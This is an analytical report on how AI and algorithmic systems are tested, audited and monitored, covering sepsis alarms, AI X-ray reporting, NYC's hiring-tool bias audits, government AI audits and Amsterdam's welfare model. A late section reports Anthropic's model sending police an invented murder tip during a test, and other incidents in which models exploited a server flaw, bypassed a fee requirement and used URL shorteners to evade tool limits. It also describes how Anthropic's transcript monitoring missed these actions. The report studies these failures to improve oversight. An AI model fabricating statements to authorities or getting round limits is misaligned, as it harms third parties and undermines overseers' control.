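Amusa and colleagues describe a sepsis model that a hospital temporarily deactivated after its alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic. Counting alerts requires no diagnoses and costs almost nothing, so even a small hospital could set a threshold for their number. But the count can't show whether the extra alerts are false, and in a pandemic many patients really are sicker.

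### When treatment changes the outcome

Treatment prompted by an alarm can prevent the outcome that the alarm predicted. The hospital then never learns what would have happened without treatment, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Suppose an alarm flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and misses another 20 cases. Before staff start acting on the alarm, 40% of flagged patients develop sepsis, and the alarm finds 40 of the 60 cases, or 67%.

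Now nurses respond to every alert, and early antibiotics prevent half of the 40 cases, so the records show sepsis in only 20 of the 100 flagged patients. The alarm appears to find 20 of 40 cases, or 50%, although it works as well as before. If the hospital had a rule to withdraw the alarm whenever fewer than 30% of flagged patients developed sepsis, it would lose an alarm that was protecting patients.

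An alert can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics around the time the patient's organs began to fail. An alert can prompt both orders. A patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason may then count as a sepsis case, and the alert would count as a correct prediction.

The researchers checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived, and found no significant difference. This is only partly reassuring because alerts from the old version, which all four health systems had used, may already have influenced the earlier rates. Prevented cases and wrongly added ones could also cancel out.

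Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose using causal inference, a family of statistical methods for estimating what would have happened under a different treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes models that predict a patient's outcome under a stated treatment, so the prediction still makes sense when doctors act on it. These methods need a record of who received which treatment and of everything important that influenced the choice. If a nurse acts because a patient "looks bad" and doesn't write it down, the estimate can be wrong.

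A simpler method is to silence the alarm for a random group of patients and compare them with the rest. But once staff depend on an alarm, a hospital may reasonably refuse to do this, which is why Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently. The best time for a silent test is before release, when the software can score patients for a few months without showing anyone the results. The hospital then learns how accurate the model is on its own patients before treatment can distort the answer, and can require a good result at the release gate. A silent test becomes outdated as patients and treatments change, so it can't replace later checks.

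### Re-reading cases at random

The sepsis alarm leaves a doctor to make the diagnosis, a check that would be lost if software reported X-rays on its own. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider letting AI issue the final report on X-rays it finds normal. UK rules currently forbid this because a person must sign every report. The idea is attractive because the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs.

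Hospitals usually find reading errors through discrepancy audits, in which they compare one radiologist's report with another's or with a later finding. If no radiologist has read the X-ray, there is no human report to compare. Incident reports alone are not enough, because staff report few problems with medical devices. Even when a missed tumour is found later, staff may not connect it to the old X-ray.

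Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has reported as normal. They have not tested the idea, but we can estimate how many errors there would be to find from studies they cite, in which AI found more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones. If half of 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, the AI could miss up to five of those and would correctly clear between 140 and 335 normal ones. If it missed five, 1.5% to 3.4% of its "normal" reports would be wrong, even though it missed only 1% of the abnormal X-rays.

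Suppose a hospital's AI issues 20,000 "normal" reports a year and 1% of them are wrong. If radiologists re-read a random 1,000, they should find about ten errors, and the hospital could put the true rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%. At two minutes per X-ray, the re-reading would take about 33 hours a year. If the error rate doubled, the yearly sample would usually reveal it, but one month's sample of about 83 X-rays would contain one or two errors instead of one or none. Random re-reading is therefore a good way to estimate the error rate but a slow way to detect an increase. The hospital would still need faster signals, such as a change in the images or in the share that the AI reports as normal.

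The radiologist should not know that the AI has already called an X-ray normal, because that could influence the reading. Such knowledge may have influenced readings at one of the two trusts that Luis and colleagues studied. The hospital could avoid this by mixing the selected X-rays into the ordinary worklist. Nash and colleagues suggest a mixed list because radiologists who see only abnormal cases may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

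The method would also help with the sepsis alarm. Wong and colleagues' definition leaves out patients with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics, although these patients most needed an alert. Doctors could find some of them by reading the records of a random sample of patients whom the alarm had not flagged. Such cases are rare, so the sample would have to be large, and doctors may disagree about whether a record shows sepsis.

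### What recalls can show

Researchers can use recall records to study AI devices without depending on what hospitals choose to report in surveys. Manufacturers recall faulty devices to correct or withdraw them, and the FDA publishes US recalls. The FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, according to Conteh and colleagues. Researchers can match recalls to the list of authorised devices, measure how long each device was on the market and look up the evidence behind its clearance.

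The time to recall can mean different things, however. A recall six months after clearance may show that the tests before release were weak, that hospitals monitored the device well, or both. A device with no recall may be sound, or nobody may have measured its accuracy. The same problem affects comparisons between devices that manufacturers tested on patients before clearance and devices that they didn't. A fair comparison must also allow for time on the market, since a device cleared in late 2025 had hardly any time to fail by the end of the year.

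Many hospital models never appear in these records. Chang and colleagues report that half of the US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had developed some of it themselves. If such a hospital finds a fault in its own model and switches it off, there is normally no product to recall, and other hospitals with similar models may not hear about the fault.

### Whether monitoring improves care

The best evidence of a benefit to patients comes from trials of the alarms. Amusa and colleagues describe a trial of an early warning system called CONCERN, which randomly assigned whole groups of patients to care with or without it. Deaths fell by 35.6% and hospital stays became 11.2% shorter, though other improvement projects may have contributed. Another trial introduced a digital warning system to hospital wards in stages and found no change in deaths, intensive care admissions or length of stay.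 Some alarms therefore seem to help and others don't, so hospitals have good reason to check whether their own alarms help patients.

None of these studies compared hospitals that monitored their AI with hospitals that used the same AI without monitoring it, so they can't show whether monitoring saved anyone. Conteh and colleagues report that a monitoring tool called DEPLOYR revealed differences between a model's accuracy on past records and its accuracy in use, but this doesn't show whether patients' health improved. The second version of Epic's alarm was more accurate than the first at four health systems, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died.

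Field studies have so far shown that monitoring can detect poor or changing performance, and in a few cases that a hospital acted on the results, but not that monitoring improves care. It is still reasonable to require monitoring where an unnoticed fault could seriously harm patients, because simple checks such as counting alerts or re-reading 1,000 X-rays a year are cheap. The case for an expensive monitoring platform is weaker, especially at a small hospital that could spend the same money on nurses to answer the alarms.

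## New York City's mandatory bias audits in practice

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars an employer from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. It combines a release gate, an outside audit and a public score. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers have since studied what employers publish, and state auditors have examined how the city enforces the law.

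### Which tools need an audit

The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not on the vendor that built it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains its scope in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and fully remote jobs attached to one. It applies to screening applicants as well as to making the final decision. It does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

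A tool needs an audit only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies score applicants with the same software. One weights the score at 40% and experience and grades at 30% each, while the other weights all three equally. Only the first company needs an audit, though a biased score could lead either one to reject an applicant.

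The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a material financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors, and the company that wants the audit chooses and pays the auditor, as frontier AI developers do. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it uses such a tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

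### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit contains 23 ratios.

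Readers usually compare these ratios with 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines from 1978. Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further but does not prove discrimination, which can also occur when the ratio is higher.

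One weakness of the rule is that it does not account for the number of applicants. If a fair tool selects half of all men and half of all women in the long run, and 50 of each apply, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 by chance about a quarter of the time. If 5,000 of each apply and a tool selects 50% of the men and 42% of the women, the ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule. Yet chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, and 400 more women would have advanced at the men's rate.

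Local Law 144 does not require a minimum ratio, whether 0.8 or any other figure. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states that the law "does not require any specific actions" after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The bank in the earlier example blocked a model with a ratio of 0.75, but a rule like New York's would have allowed the model once the audit was online. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires thresholds for hiring tools but no outside check.

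Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, but the employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and five women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 5%/15% = 0.33.

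### What a missing report means

Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
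| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The counts are probably somewhat low because the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices that employers send by email. The sample also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. Still, a real applicant would be unlikely to search more thoroughly than the students, who clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for a report, often without success.

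An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or falls outside it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for it. The study therefore does not show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. The right-hand column below shows how the city's rules apply to each explanation.

| Why a report or notice may be missing | Has the employer broken the law? |
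|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
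| It has published the document where few people would find it | Possibly, because the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

The researchers could therefore count the employers that complied, but not all those required to comply. A follow-up survey did not help much. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but checking would require knowing how much weight each one gives to its software's scores. One employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

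Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. If each day counts as one violation, a company that breaks the law for a full year can be fined at most $547,500, but publishing a low ratio could help rejected applicants or a federal agency bring a much more expensive case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fell below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These interviews support the suspicion that employers publish mainly favourable audits, but they don't show how common this is.

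*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes how the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against disparate impact, which covers practices that unfairly disadvantage a group, even unintentionally. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, strongly supports that protection. If federal agencies stop bringing disparate-impact cases, employers have less to fear from publishing a low ratio but also less reason to fix the tool behind it. Applicants can still sue, and state and city discrimination laws still apply.

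### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, including some vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had overwritten old reports by posting new ones at the same web address, so the old reports were lost unless someone had saved them.

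In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race or ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

This seems to contradict the finding by Wright and colleagues that only nine of 386 ratios were low, but the two studies count different things. If each ratio has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 independent ratios, excluding those that equal 1 by definition, has about a 38% chance of containing at least one low ratio. The rest of the difference could come from the larger and later sample. Because the chance of at least one low ratio grows with the number of ratios, a single low ratio in an audit with many small groups is weak evidence against a tool.

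Many of the ratios are hard to trust, whether or not they suggest bias. About 75% of the reports used historical data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the source for the other 9%. The city allows test data when there is too little real data and sets no requirements for its quality. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores usually differ little between large groups, however biased the tool is.

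Historical data can mislead too, because employers may combine their data with those of other companies that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool selects 50 men and 50 women. At the tenth, which sets its cut-off differently, it selects 50 men and 25 women. The combined selection rates are 50% for men and 47.5% for women, a ratio of 0.95, and the tenth employer can publish that figure although its own ratio is 0.5. An employer must contribute data to the pool before relying on it, unless it is using the tool for the first time.

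Gerchick and colleagues also found unexplained identical results in reports from different employers, which they call "silent duplicates". Pooling may be the reason, but a reader can't tell whether a report describes the employer's own applicants. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job for which the employer used the tool.

An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because the denominator is the selection rate of the most-selected group. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors had combined data or chosen the comparison group differently.

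Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city adopted this exemption because small samples give unreliable ratios, but a percentage is a poor measure of sample size. If 50,000 people apply, a group of 900 falls below 2% but is large enough to give a fairly precise selection rate. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, employers used the exemption to leave out 20% of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

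### How missing data can move a ratio across 0.8

Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and many don't. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more than half. Auditors must report how many applicants have missing data but leave them out of the ratios. The city also forbids auditors to infer an applicant's sex or race, for example from a name, which avoids wrong guesses but means the data stays missing.

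Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference applicants with missing demographic data could make. If a tool selected s of a group's a known applicants, and x applicants have no demographic data, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x). Both limits assume that all x applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

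Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. The table shows how this ratio changes under different assumptions about those 40 applicants, with the men's rate held at 50%.

| Assumption about the 40 | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 45/100 = 45% | 0.90 |
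| All women, none selected | 45/140 = 32% | 0.64 |
| All women, all selected | 85/140 = 61% | 1.21 |
| Half women, none of those women selected | 45/120 = 38% | 0.75 |
| Half women, all of those women selected | 65/120 = 54% | 1.08 |

The second and third rows are extreme, but an even split between men and women could also take the ratio below 0.8. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28% could if they were distributed like the known applicants. These percentages are limits on what is possible, not estimates of how many tools are biased. The second assumption still allows for the possibility that the tool rejected every unknown applicant in a group.

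The auditor usually has the tool's decisions for applicants whose demographics are unknown and could publish their selection rate, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool selected 19 of the 40, that would rule out both extreme cases, but the true ratio could still be low if the selected and rejected applicants were split unevenly enough between groups. It would be more useful to persuade more applicants to answer the demographic questions, perhaps by explaining that the employer uses the data only for the audit.

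### How the city enforced the law

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 audit report found enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed published bias audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

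The most detailed summary is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from DCI Consulting Group. DCI sells bias audits, and all the silent duplicates that Gerchick and colleagues found were in its reports. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers published the results. The department had a formal investigation procedure and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it largely used neither.

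The 32 companies came from lists by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had published an audit, so they had at least tried to comply or wanted to appear to. The comparison shows that the department overlooked problems in documents it reviewed. It does not cover employers that use such tools but publish nothing, and null compliance makes those employers much harder to find.

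The department relied on complaints to find those employers, but complaints rarely reached it. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring tools, and operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the department received only two complaints about these tools during the period. Applicants also can't complain about a tool unless they know it was used, and an employer that illegally gives no notice keeps them from finding out.

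The department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had given the City Council her own explanation in June 2025, saying that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also mentioned the small number of complaints and described an "education-first approach". In reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it would see little evidence either way, because it rarely looks for violations and most callers can't reach it.

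Uncertainty about the department's powers may have been part of the problem. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it.

The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to fix its handling of complaints, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and interview companies or ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The accepted changes should improve the review of published audits, but the refusals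 left employers that publish no audits almost as unlikely to face enforcement as before.

### Whether the audits are for show

Critics call it "audit washing" when a company uses a weak audit to make a system look fair. Gerchick and colleagues found some support for this criticism. One vendor claimed its audit ensured that its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another report, based entirely on test data, marked every result green. A third auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no case of that auditor failing a tool. The law does not require a verdict or set rules for one, so auditors and vendors can supply their own.

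More than half of the audits, however, contained a ratio below 0.8, which an employer interested only in appearances would have avoided publishing. Without the law, most of these figures would probably have stayed private. Their publication allowed Gerchick and colleagues to combine them into a public dataset, which other researchers can use to compare tools and auditors or check the calculations.

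Wright and colleagues criticise the law's design but also make the best case for it. They argue that it forces employers to measure what their tools do and to ask whether they need them. It has also created a market for auditors, who can develop methods and experience that later laws could use. One employer in their survey had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Biased software may therefore make fewer decisions, but the people who replaced it may be just as biased, and nobody has to audit them. The law does not produce the data needed to tell whether hiring has become fairer.

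Much of the trouble comes from how the city drafted the law, and a new version could fix it. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it. More employers would have to pay for audits, including some that hardly look at the scores, but an inspector could tell from the software alone whether the law applied. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool. An employer that used a tool without a registered audit would then be breaking the law, and the city would have a complete list of the tools in use.

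A passing mark is harder to get right. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum ratio, although they admit that any figure would be arbitrary and blunt. Unless the law also took the number of applicants into account, a fixed minimum of 0.8 would often ban fair tools at small employers, as the example with 50 men and 50 women shows. It would also give employers a stronger reason to choose whichever data produced the best ratio. A sensible compromise would be to require employers to investigate and explain a low ratio, and to ban the tool only if they could not show that it measured something the job required.

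### What changed in 2026

The law's text and rules appear to be unchanged, but the agency that enforces them has new leadership and more money. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January, appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as its commissioner. Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani Appoints Pro Labor Lawyer to Run Worker Protection Agency* (2025) quotes Mamdani's promise to double the agency's funding. By November, the agency had more staff, a larger budget and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

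In a speech in the autumn, Levine set out the administration's AI strategy and emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). That approach suits Local Law 144, which the department could always have enforced more strictly. But the department has to divide its staff between enforcing this law and its work on hidden fees, subscriptions and personalised prices, where the victims are easier to find.

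Filing a complaint has become simpler. The department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists the three violations that people can report (no audit, no published summary and no notice) and links to an online form that doesn't require an account. In August, the page still listed July 2023 as the date when enforcement "will begin". A bill introduced in the City Council in May would create an office for AI oversight with its own complaint portal. According to Hoodline, the office could recommend enforcement but would not impose fines.

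The new research division could look for violations without waiting for complaints, which the department declined to do in 2025. It could start by asking vendors which employers in the city use their tools, then compare their answers with the published audits. The law might not cover an employer that uses a tool but has no published audit, but the department could demand to see how the employer uses the scores, which no researcher or job applicant can do.

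## Inspections and incidents in single organisations

The New York State Comptroller, who found New York City's enforcement of its hiring law ineffective, has also examined how governments in the state manage their own AI. Inspectors like him can demand documents that researchers and job applicants never see. Incidents can reveal just as much because they test controls under unplanned conditions, but the public learns of them only if someone discloses them.

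### New York's audits of government AI

A 2023 audit by State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli found that New York City lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). Such a framework sets common rules on who approves an AI tool, how agencies test it and who monitors it, and is meant to stop agencies from relying on unchecked tools.

A follow-up audit published on 27 August 2026 found that the city had "partially implemented" all three of the earlier recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city's technology office still had to finish its requirements for approving AI tools, which would be a release gate, and its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, which could include threshold monitoring. The city as a whole therefore had neither control fully in place more than three years after the first audit.

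"Partially implemented" could describe a first draft or a nearly finished policy. The list of missing procedures is more informative, and probably reliable, because an auditor can easily check whether a written procedure exists. It is harder to know whether the gaps harmed anyone, because some agencies may test their tools carefully under their own rules, and a city with excellent rules could ignore them.

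An April 2025 audit by New York State Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli covered four state agencies (NYPPL, *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second*, 2025) and found the state's central guidance and oversight inadequate. Agencies were using AI in areas from prison surveillance to elder care. They mostly had to work out their own responsibilities from a brief state policy with no means of enforcement, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). The state had no inventory of its AI systems, so nobody can say how many went into use untested.

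The New York City Comptroller, a separate official, examined the AI chatbot on MyCity, an online portal for city services. The technology office that still has to finish the approval rules is responsible for the portal. The Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concludes that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. A release gate that required only a signed form would probably have let the chatbot through, but a required minimum share of correct answers might have kept it offline.

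### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, inspected individual systems against an audit framework it had published in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It developed the framework in consultation with many government organisations, because the government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms. The criteria cover governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as access rights. Each of these areas also includes ethical questions.

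In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the framework to nine algorithms. Some supported routine work, such as sending traffic fines to the right address, while others made decisions partly automatically. Six did not meet basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in an algorithm that predicts where crimes are likely.

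This is strong evidence about those nine systems, because the Court is independent of the organisations and judged them all by the same published criteria. But failing those criteria does not prove that an algorithm harmed anyone, since an algorithm can work well and still fail because too many employees have access to its data.

The result is also weak evidence about Dutch government algorithms in general. According to *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Court chose the nine after a risk analysis, so they may have been worse than average. Even if it had picked them at random, six failures out of nine would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 30% to 93%.

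Switching a system off can also cause problems, as one case in the audit shows. The Social Insurance Bank, a Dutch benefits agency, had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. Staff then had to do more of the work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A rule that requires an organisation to withdraw an algorithm should therefore also specify who will take over its work.

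In October 2024 the Court published a broader count. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, of which 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments. The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them. Only 5%, about 22 systems, were in the official register of algorithms, though some of the others may be minor office tools that hardly need registering. The count did not include a second inspection of the original nine systems, so it does not show whether the six that failed had improved.

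### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam is a rare documented case of an organisation that tested a high-risk model and abandoned it because of the results. From 2021 the city developed Smart Check to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation. An employee reviewed each application it flagged. The model used 15 data points and learned from past cases. The controls, a bias test before use and a pilot on real applications, were meant to catch a model that wrongly singled out some groups.

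The first test showed bias against migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which gives some past cases more influence on the model and others less. They could, for instance, give more weight to past cases of migrants whose applications had turned out to be in order, so that the model would flag fewer people like them.

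In its public register entry for the pilot of the revised model, the City of Amsterdam listed the bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach and cited the results for almost all the sensitive characteristics, including age, country of birth and nationality. The city committed to deciding after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for its citizens. But "better" is not a threshold, and two officials could reasonably have interpreted the same results differently.

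In the pilot, Smart Check showed a different bias, against Dutch nationals and women. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective and scrapped it.

A correction that works on old cases can fail on new ones for several reasons. The new applicants may differ from the old ones. If a model always flags about 100 applications in 1,000, flagging fewer migrants also means flagging more people from other groups. Chance can also produce a gap between groups. Suppose a pilot includes 400 women and 400 men whose applications are all in order, and the model wrongly flags 40 of the women and 32 of the men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men. A city therefore needs to decide before a pilot how large a gap it will tolerate and how many applicants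 it needs to detect one.

The account is unusually reliable because journalists could examine the model themselves instead of relying on the city's description. In response to a public records request, the city gave MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw several versions of the model and data on its assessments of real applicants. But most published accounts derive from this one investigation, so they are not independent confirmation of each other.

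The release gate stopped Smart Check only after the model had processed live applications. A silent test of the kind hospitals can run before release would have spared those applicants a possible wrongful investigation, but it would have shown less about how staff respond to a flag. Dropping the model did not guarantee that Amsterdam's checks would be fair, since the employees who now choose whom to investigate may also be biased.

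### A false murder tip in Anthropic's logs

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. It was taking part in an automated test, with instructions to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a tip form, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

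A written instruction was the first control to fail. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open accounts, log in, give personal data or send anything destructive, but had not banned filling in forms. The instruction left the model to decide whether a false tip was "destructive". Software that blocked all form submissions would not have relied on the model's judgement.

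The second control was the log. It recorded the tip, but nobody acted on the record for more than two months.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery. By then, nearly nine-tenths of the delay before Anthropic told the police had passed. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Many reporting deadlines, such as the AI Act's usual 15 days, limit only the time after discovery. Anthropic notified the police nine days after discovery, so it would have met such a deadline even though the tip had gone unnoticed since July.

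The most likely reason for the slow detection is that Anthropic's monitoring was not designed to catch this kind of action. Its searches that summer had focused on models breaking into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, which is more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test, and found three such incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting records to share with the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

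Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Simple software checked them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is some evidence that the search works, but weak evidence, because a search that misses three in ten incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so other kinds of incident may have been harder to recognise.

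It is unclear whether this search included the run that produced the tip. If it did, the tip may not have stood out among cases of hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) treats the tip and similar behaviour as much less severe than those incidents. It also covers models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee requirement for accessing data, and used URL shorteners to evade a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

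Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The suspension is a sensible stopgap because it prevents such actions whether or not anyone detects them. But it also makes the tests less realistic, so Anthropic will learn less about what a model would do with access, such as whether it would submit a real police form.

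The police independently confirmed the central facts. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. So a spam filter unrelated to AI safety kept the tip from wasting detectives' time. The other cases rely more heavily on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot easily check its judgement that the impact was "minimal".

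### Waymo's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict a company's permit while its driverless cars are in use, because it cannot spend two months reading their logs before it acts. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

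Waymo stopped its freeway rides in California because the regulator restricted them, then voluntarily stopped them in the other places where it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists those places as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the California restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems.

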